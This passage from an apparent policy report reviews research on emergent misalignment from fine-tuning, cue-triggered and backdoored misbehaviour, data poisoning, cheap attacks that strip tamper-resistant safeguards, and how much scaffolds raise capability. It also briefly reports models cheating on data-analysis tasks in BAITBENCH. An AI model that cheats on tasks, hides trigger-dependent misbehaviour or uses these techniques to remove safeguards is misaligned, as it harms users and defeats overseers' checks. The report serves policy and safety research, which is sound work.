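Rao and colleagues saw an even faster recovery, after only 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the model then seemed immune to further bad training. But their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They used a different model and different data, so their result does not refute OpenAI's, but it shows that the effect of a superficial feature of the data can easily be mistaken for recovery.

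Dubiński and colleagues raised a more serious doubt. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. Asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, and they found it after several treatments that appeared to have worked:

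| Training | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions about the sea or fish |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% when the answer had to be a Python string |
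| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% with a teaching purpose in the question |

Later training on harmless chats worked far better than mixing, leaving a small remainder of 0.41 per cent. Mixing is closer to what happens by accident, since a modifier who collects data from many places will usually get some bad examples among many good ones. With plain questions, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment only once 25 per cent of the health answers or 75 per cent of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5 per cent of the data was bad.

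Stopping training sooner may prevent the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved copies of their models at intervals during training on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Betley and colleagues, who had studied this question in a single model, doubted that early stopping would help. Early stopping failed with reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared long before the models had learned the task, although that subject overlaps with the test questions. For GPT-4o, where customers cannot choose among saved copies so freely, a much lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) removed about three-quarters of the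 misalignment with little loss of performance on the task. These precautions help only a modifier who already suspects a problem, and early stopping also requires tests for misalignment during training.

### How common is it?

The effect varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both training runs on insecure code. Those two models had more than 200 billion parameters each, and across all the models the effect grew with size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another replication, by Dickson, that found rates well below 1 per cent in open-weight models.

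The broadest comparison is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded items on the subject of the training data, and measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

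shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which had also become less capable, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079. The Gemma and Qwen models were the newest, and model size made no clear difference.

These results are too limited to conclude that new models are immune. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of it unchanged. Gemma-4-31B had a low average shift, but its shift for deception was 0.425. With that shift, a model that was deceptive on half of the deception items would become deceptive on 71 per cent of them. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results varied from run to run.

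The choice of test questions also matters. Betley's group picked the eight standard questions partly because they produced striking answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate for GPT-4o was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance, instead of 20. The higher figure therefore overstates the effect on the model's general behaviour. But the eight questions can also miss real changes. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code averaged zero on them while discrimination rose by 0.18 on the broader measure. Fine-tuning affects the answers to some questions more than others, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

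The best reason to doubt that emergent misalignment is common in commercial fine-tuning is that nearly all the datasets used to study it are synthetic and deliberately wrong. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions barely changed. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on accurate discharge summaries probably faces little risk of emergent misalignment, though the model may still comply with some requests it used to refuse. The risk is more plausible for a company that trains a coding assistant on old, unreviewed code, or an advice service on answers collected from forums. Nobody has measured how often such projects go wrong.

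### A fault the modifier may not see

People who remove a model's refusals generally know they are doing so, and developers and regulators expected that kind of misuse. Emergent misalignment could lead a careful business to release a hostile model by accident. Testing the new skill would not reveal the fault, and testing refusals might not either. Rao and colleagues ran a standard set of harmful requests on their misaligned model and found no strong sign of the fault, because it appears in answers to harmless questions. If the misalignment depends on a cue, even a test designed to find it may miss it.

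An attacker could exploit this by planting bad examples in data that others will use. Betley and colleagues showed that training can produce a model that misbehaves only when a chosen word appears in the request. The modifier would then be a victim, along with the people who use its model.

The original developer is not much better placed to foresee these changes, even when it hosts the fine-tuning and can inspect the data. OpenAI's service accepted the poisoned recipes. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether inspection could work in principle. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, then gave leading AI models a sample of the training data and asked how likely each of 16 faults was to increase. Given one case where the fault had increased and one where it had not, the best model would rank the two correctly about 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per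 cent for guessing. A purpose-built system reached 80 per cent and flagged harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Its yes-or-no predictions were still wrong about three times in ten on an equal mix of cases where the fault had and had not increased.

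## Tests of safeguards meant to survive modification

The safeguards that failed in the earlier experiments were all added after pre-training. Filters and monitoring cannot protect an open-weight model either, so the remaining option is to build stronger protection into the weights. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how well such protection survives later changes.

Developers have two main ways to make safeguards survive modification. They can leave dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it, or they can train the finished model to resist later fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues require only that either method make a safeguard more expensive to remove, because a modifier can remove any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Removing ordinary safety training costs between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, and a better defence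 would have to raise that cost a great deal.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The fullest test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI. The researchers tried to produce models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons but otherwise normal abilities.

The filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data. In the more careful version, a small language model trained to recognise the unwanted material then classified the rest. This version took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. A cruder version removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents, including a good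 deal of harmless science.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the data. They tested the models with harmless multiple-choice questions on background knowledge, like those used to measure the safety gap. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess. They also used a harder format in which the models could not compare the possible answers. In this format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. These models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

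Next they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers of the kind the filter had excluded. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after pre-training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its own internal activity on a dangerous subject. A hospital fine-tuning a filtered model on discharge summaries would therefore be unlikely to bring back weapons knowledge by accident.

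Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models did well. A scaffold with a search tool could supply such text automatically. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped this method from working, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

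O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read the abstract without a model's help. This is a fair reply when one page holds the whole answer, but a weaker one when the work requires knowing what to search for and how to combine the results. Human experts do this better than novices. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models with knowledge of a subject also search it better than models without that knowledge.

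Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work when the dangerous knowledge comes from a small, recognisable part of the training data, such as a branch of science. It has not reliably prevented toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge, so it does little to protect refusals or prevent emergent misalignment. Nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. How the filtering is done also matters, since one attempt for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective.

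### The price of putting it back

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and deliberately undertrained, which leaves open how filtering would affect frontier models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) looked for a trend across model sizes, training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the medical words and phrases within them.

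Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without the medical words predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Removing only the words also preserved more knowledge of related biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

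Its lead under fine-tuning was smaller. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as undoing a standard form of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After whole-document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, it took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold advantage over the defences they compared with filtering, but they used a larger model and scored answers to questions, whereas Rathi and Radford measured how well the model predicted text. Filtering was the more durable defence in both studies, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

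Even the more durable defence, filtering the pretraining data, is cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing. Their own experiment used models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

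The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. In their experiment, larger models also needed more fine-tuning data relative to their pre-training, but Rathi and Radford found the reverse in language models.

These prices leave out the cost of obtaining suitable data, which may matter more than the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made research collection of about 24,000 papers. Producing that collection and its companion datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and material with truly dangerous details would probably be harder to assemble. But for the protein models, most of the relevant data is public. A filter therefore protects best when the missing material is scarce. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that somebody may also have to control access to the data or the models. Nobody has yet worked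 out how good a modifier's data would need to be.

### Training the weights to resist

Tamper-resistant training, unlike filtering, can be applied to a model that is already trained. It is meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail.

One well-known method, TAR, trains a model against simulated attacks. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples and measures how harmful the copy has become. The developer then adjusts the original's weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would be more likely to refuse. The training also keeps the original's answers to harmless requests close to what they were. The developer repeats this cycle hundreds of times.

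Another method, SEAM, is meant to arrange a model's weights so that changes that make the model more harmful also make it worse at everything else. An attacker who persists should end up with a model that complies with every request but is useless.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested both methods against changes that involve no fine-tuning. The techniques needed few resources and were already well known, but nobody had tried them systematically on these defences. Across several small models and three sets of harmful requests, the share of requests that produced harmful answers rose from mostly below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. The table gives results for the more effective technique on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

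| Set of harmful requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection here. TAR did better, but its low HarmBench figure is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 77 per cent for what appears to be the same test. The percentages also reflect the results of a persistent attacker, since Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the change produced a harmful answer.

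TAR made the model more resistant but much less capable. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68 to 47 per cent, while SEAM's version scored 63 per cent. Few businesses would choose a model that had lost so much ability, so a developer competing for users has little reason to release one.

Kuo and colleagues then designed a countermeasure that simulates the new attack during training, as TAR does with fine-tuning. They say it reduces the attacks' success by 10 to 20 per cent, although some of their results show larger drops. On a small Gemma model, it cut the success rate from 80 to 64 per cent when added to SEAM and from 76 to 55 per cent when added to TAR. Nothing they tried lowered the rate to that of an unattacked model.

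Both defences assume that an attacker has to teach the model to be harmful, but the models had already learned the harmful material in pre-training. The added training mostly blocked one way of retrieving it. This is also the best argument for filtering the pre-training data, which leaves much less for an attacker to retrieve.

### Why good results often fail to hold up

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many steps of harmful fine-tuning it takes for the unwanted behaviour or knowledge to return. Some instead measure the number of training examples or tokens, the computation or the attacker's effort. A step can involve a few examples or many, so two defences that both survive 1,000 steps may not be equally strong.

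In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues found that defences held up much less well in outside tests than in their inventors' own. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples or steps. In outside tests, the best defences applied after pre-training lasted only several hundred steps, and most failed within dozens.

Designers of a defence typically train a model against a narrow set of attacks and then test it against similar ones. The defence can fail when an outsider changes the learning rate or the training data. Outsiders can also alter weights without fine-tuning, for instance by compressing a model or merging it with another, and defences have been tested much less against these changes. Hossain and colleagues add that designers use different tests of safety and ability, so readers cannot tell which defence is best. For this reason they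 built TamperBench, the common test that all five defended models failed.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show that a safeguard can appear to withstand retraining at one learning rate and fail at another. The models they retrained included nine versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each treated with a different method for suppressing dangerous knowledge. These nine initially scored 20 to 34 per cent on biology questions, where guessing would get 25. At one learning rate, an average of 23 to 70 steps brought all nine above 60 per cent. At a learning rate ten times lower, the score of the version treated with TAR, one of the nine methods, had barely changed after 510 steps.

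The same paper gives a theoretical reason to doubt one large family of defences. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, which must be smaller where the model's error is more sensitive to each change. A developer can rearrange the weights to increase this sensitivity without altering the model's answers, which makes later training very slow. Rosati and colleagues built such a defence and proved that it works against someone who trains the model in the normal way. They also proved that an attacker who understands the method can restore normal speed by enlarging the model, and that the added size grows only linearly. The proof covers their own defence and others that work by slowing training, but not data filtering. Defences that slow training might still keep a business from damaging its model by accident.

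The *Deep Ignorance* result deserves some of the same caution. The 10,000-step figure comes from a test by the filter's own designers, who say other attacks would probably do better. They tried several kinds of attack and ran more fine-tuning than earlier studies had, but they do not consider 10,000 steps a large amount in absolute terms, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps can usually run thousands.

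### What a law could require of developers

No developer knows how to make an open-weight model keep its safeguards whatever a modifier does, so a law could not reasonably require it. For a model with dangerous knowledge, such a rule would amount to a ban on releasing the weights. A legislature that wants that ban should adopt it openly and weigh it against the benefits of open models.

A duty to filter pre-training data is more realistic. It could be limited to a few subjects, such as the biology most relevant to weapons, where the unwanted material is fairly distinct and filtering adds little to the cost of training. The duty would have to apply before training starts, because a developer who filters the data later has to train the model again. It is uncertain how well filtering would work on the leading open-weight models, which are far larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter limit of the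 published experiments. The evidence does not yet support a duty to filter material on hacking.

The strongest case is for a duty to test. Before releasing weights, a developer can remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on relevant data, connect it to a search tool, and measure what it can then do. Tse and colleagues also call for such worst-case testing. The testing doesn't depend on any defence working, and it gives the developer and the regulator a better estimate of the danger while they can still delay the release or limit it to vetted users. Outside testers should do at least part of it, because inventors' own results have often failed to hold up.

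The law would also have to set a minimum effort for the tests, or a developer could pass by choosing a weak one. Testers cannot try every possible modification, and a model that withstands $100 of fine-tuning may fail after $10,000 of it. A useful rule would therefore specify the computing budget, skill and data that testers must have, and would require them to try modifications that need no training.

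Even a duty just to publish the results would change current practice. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a few sentences, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after harmful fine-tuning. The other developers may have done more than they reported, but a regulator, or a hospital choosing a model, would have no way to know.

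## Measurements of how much scaffolding raises capability

A modifier can make a released model more capable by writing a better scaffold, without changing its weights. Tamper-resistant weights do not prevent this, and the developer's test results apply only to the scaffold its testers used. Regulators and developers need to know how much scaffolding raises capability, so that regulators can decide which modifications are serious and developers can decide whether a model is safe to release.

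### One bug, step by step

Suppose the hospital's prescription program rejects any dose written with a decimal comma, and a programmer gives the bug report to a language model. Without a scaffold, the model can only write one answer, and it has never seen the program's code. With a scaffold, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. The scaffold puts the bug report into the model's input, along with a list of tools the model can request, and asks for a plan. The model writes that it will find the code that reads doses, correct it and test the result.
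2. The model outputs a request to search the code for the word "dose". The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input.
3. The model outputs a change to one file. The scaffold makes the change and runs the program's tests, two of which fail because the new code mishandles whole numbers.
4. The scaffold passes the error messages back, and the model outputs a second version. The cycle continues until the tests pass or the scaffold reaches its limit on steps or cost.

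The model retains nothing between steps except what the scaffold puts into its next input. On a long job, the record of earlier steps grows too large to include in full, so the scaffold's designer has to choose what to keep, shorten or drop.

Scaffold designs vary a great deal. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes several. The simplest, ReAct, just repeats the cycle of action and result. In METR's own Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, other copies propose actions, and others rate them. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are closer to ReAct but have much longer instructions and better tools for editing files.

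This helps even a model that can already do every step, partly because the tests supply facts the model did not have. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) adds that, in theory, a model may be able to carry out each step of a procedure but lack the capacity to carry out the whole procedure by itself. Its experiments use models trained from scratch on nested brackets and on the puzzle game Sokoban, so they illustrate the point in a very simple setting.

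On a narrow job, a scaffold that handles most of the steps can make a weak model as useful as a frontier one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which a model had to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The test's standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. Two frontier models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model in it scored 96.8. The scoring program was also faulty, since it gave invented records the same mark as correct ones, but all the models still tied when the researchers scored them properly. The scores spread out only when the researchers also left the retrying and cleaning to the models, ranging from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open-weight models.

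### Converting gains into training compute

A rise of ten points on a mathematics test and a rise of ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues, whose 2023 survey found that most improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, needed a common unit to say so. They called it the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in four steps:

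1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, used as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance p without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

If a model trained with 10^24 operations performs as well with a scaffold as a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations does without one, the gain is 5.

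The clearest case is Toolformer, a model of about 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the smaller model's original training took 1.5 × 10^22 operations and GPT-3's took 3.1 × 10^23, about 20 times as many. A model without the fine-tuning and tools would thus have needed more than 20 times the training compute to match Toolformer. The fine-tuning took about 10^19 operations, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the original training.

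The gain depended heavily on the task. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with only seven times its compute, and in translation it showed no significant improvement even though it had a translation tool. A calculator improves little besides a model's arithmetic, while more training tends to improve nearly everything, so a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. Toolformer also combines fine-tuning, which trained the model to call tools, with scaffolding, the ordinary software that ran them.

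Davidson and colleagues cover prompts, tools, agents, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Their estimates include these:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, compared with the bare model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser | Above 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Same |
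| Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions | Above 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Writing 100 answers and submitting the one a trained checker rates highest | Above 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, above 67 in mathematics | 10% | Same |

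The gains range from none to more than 3,900, the highest being for training a model to follow instructions in the way human raters prefer. That figure is inflated because the training optimised exactly what the raters then judged. The one-time costs exclude labour. In one case, people had to label 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would have taken about 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

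The running costs matter much more to a company with millions of users than to someone who wants a single result. A task that costs a few cents with the bare model would cost a few dollars at 80 times the price.

### What the survey could not measure

Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from the papers that introduced each technique rather than running experiments, and the inventors of a technique have reason to pick tests on which it does well. Usually Davidson and colleagues could calculate only a minimum for the improvement, by finding a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in design and training data, so compute alone may not explain the difference between them.

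Some of the larger models in these comparisons had too little training for their size, which made extra compute look less effective and the improvements look larger by comparison. Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they recalculated it with newer models. A very high gain can also mean that more training hardly helps on that test. A simple curve fitted to the results for cleaned mathematical text combined with a majority vote among answers gave a gain of 1.2 million. The researchers found some of these estimates implausible.

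The method also fails for the scaffolds that matter most here. A bare model cannot run a program's tests or browse the web, however much compute goes into training it, so C′ is undefined. The survey gives no estimate for several of its scaffolds because suitable data were lacking. It also does not show what happens when a modifier combines several improvements. Davidson and colleagues suspect the gains overlap, so two improvements worth a factor of 10 each would together be worth less than a factor of 100.

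*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a result similar to Toolformer's. Strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8 per cent on four tests when asked directly. With the best of these scaffolds, it beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four. The gains were greatest where ordinary code could do much of the reasoning, and some of the added skill came from the stronger models that wrote the code. Still, nobody retrained GPT-5.4-mini, and a modifier could use the same method with an open-weight model.

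The survey is good evidence that inexpensive changes can produce large gains, but it doesn't reliably show how large any one gain is. To measure that, a researcher has to keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this with GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He pre-registered the study, which means that he published his predictions and methods before collecting the data. He gave five models 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds:

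- ReAct, the simple cycle of action and result.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts and a third reviews progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh start.

Starace predicted that at least one model's accuracy on the easier questions would differ by 10 percentage points or more between its best and worst scaffolds. He also predicted that the three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, would have smaller gaps than the mid-tier models. The table excludes runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service.

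| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

The first prediction held, but partly because one scaffold hurt performance. Haiku, the smallest model, did far worse on the easier questions with planner-then-executor than with the other two scaffolds. The second prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones. There, Opus, the most capable Claude model, had the largest gap in the study, with accuracy rising from 56 per cent with ReAct to 84 per cent with planner-actor-rater. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had smaller gaps than the mid-tier models, so the result is stronger evidence against a general rule than for the opposite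 rule.

The 28-point gap halves to 14 if every failed run is counted as a wrong answer. The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct could operate a web browser, while the others had a web search and a text editor. The two scaffolds that shared a set of tools helped Opus by similar amounts, so Starace's data cannot separate the effect of planning from the effect of the tools. He had also meant to let the models reason at length before answering but turned this off to save money. Models that already plan during such reasoning might gain less from a scaffold that makes them plan.

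The scaffolds also changed how the models worked. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool requests per attempt, compared with about nine and six for the other two scaffolds. Attempts that had an error partway through still ended in a correct answer 38 per cent of the time with ReAct, compared with 57 per cent with planner-actor-rater and 51 per cent with planner-then-executor.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment on programming. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects with hidden tests for the repairs. A minimal scaffold could not recover from errors. A second shortened the model's input and retried failed tool requests, and a third also checked each step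 and could return to an earlier state.

GLM-5.1 scored 52.5 per cent in the minimal scaffold and 65.5 per cent in the fullest, and the other two models gained 8.5 points each. Changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. The researchers conclude that scaffolds often matter more than models in long tasks of this kind, but they had picked these three models because their scores were close, so the comparison was bound to make model choice look unimportant. The more useful result for judging modifiers is that GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, scored 10.5 points higher in the fullest scaffold than GPT-5.4 did in the minimal one.

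Adding parts to a scaffold doesn't always help. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added five common components one at a time to a minimal scaffold and tested each on writing whole programs. Better-defined tools and helper agents with a specific job, such as comparing the program's behaviour with the original, gave the most consistent gains. Shortening the record and adding general-purpose helper agents could make results worse. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and tools raised it by 3.3, but rewriting the general instructions alone lowered it by 2.3. Someone modifying a model therefore needs some skill, or a good published scaffold to copy.

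### Whether different scaffolds agree

If every scaffold raised every model by the same amount, testers could pick any one of them and still learn which model was most capable. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested whether this works, using more than 30,000 runs from public comparisons of AI agents. They calculated what they call inter-scaffold reliability, which is close to 1 if two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order on the same tasks, and close to 0 if the rankings would have little in common. In simplified form:

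inter-scaffold reliability = differences between models that both scaffolds show ÷ (those differences + differences specific to one pairing of model and scaffold + chance variation)

Across nine sets of tasks, the reliability ranged from 0.15, for using live websites, to 0.85, for reproducing the results of scientific papers. Most of the sets had been run with only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are rough. The lowest could plausibly lie anywhere from near zero to 0.58, and the highest from 0.63 to 0.95. A low reliability doesn't mean that scaffolds raise capability a great deal. A scaffold that doubled every model's score would leave the models' order unchanged and so would not lower the reliability.

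Testing models with more scaffolds would make their ranking more reliable than adding more tasks would. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model's rank by at most 0.10, because each new task repeats the same bias towards models that suit the scaffold.

Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score much. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. Only 52 problems were solved by all five. The best scaffold missed 37 that at least one of the others solved, and each of the other four missed between 65 and 82 such problems. Some of this difference is due to chance, since repeated runs of a single scaffold would also vary somewhat. But someone who needs a particular problem solved can try all five scaffolds, so a tester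 who used only the best one would underestimate what that person could do.

### Comparisons that found little or nothing

Early in 2026, METR tested whether its simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model can complete tasks of that length about half the time. To judge the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5 per cent. Giving Claude Code four times as much text to work with hardly changed its result.

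These products may have been at a disadvantage. Their makers designed them for a programmer who checks in occasionally, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help when there was no user to respond. METR had also chosen a scaffold that suited each model, since early results suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The experiment therefore shows that a competent scaffold may do as well as one that a large company has tuned for its own models. It doesn't show how the models would have done with a bad scaffold or none.

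*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found little difference in success between scaffolds. For two models in several scaffolds, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But one scaffold could use up to 40 times as much text per solved task as another. A modifier might therefore mainly make the same capability cheaper to use, which matters to anyone who wants to use it thousands of times.

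At the other end, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which one lightweight coding model's success rate varied by 44 points across six scaffolds. A spread this wide probably depends on how bad the worst scaffold is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent on a 50-task version of SWE-bench in a scaffold designed for software and 34 per cent in a general-purpose one. Much of that gap comes from a poor match between scaffold and task, which any competent modifier would avoid.

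There is less evidence that scaffolds change how models behave than that they change what models can do. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave models data-analysis tasks that offered a way to cheat, and found that moving two of the models to a different scaffold did not significantly change how often they cheated. In the new scaffold, GPT-5.4 cheated about 5 percentage points more often and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 4 points less. This is one test of one kind of misconduct, but it is consistent with the distinction between making a model more capable and weakening its safeguards.

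### Do better models need scaffolds less?

If models come to plan, check and retry by themselves, scaffolds will add less, and this source of risk will shrink without any regulation. The best evidence of this happening is from SWE-bench Verified. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for several generations of Claude. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, grouped together in the paper, scores with open scaffolds ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, a spread of 4.4 points.

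These two ranges are a poor basis for comparison. The 33.6 per cent score comes from a June 2024 entry, which predates the October version of the model that other entries used. Without that entry, the older model's spread is less than 5 points. In the newer group, the lowest score is from Opus 4 and the other two are from Opus 4.5, so part of that spread comes from the change of model.

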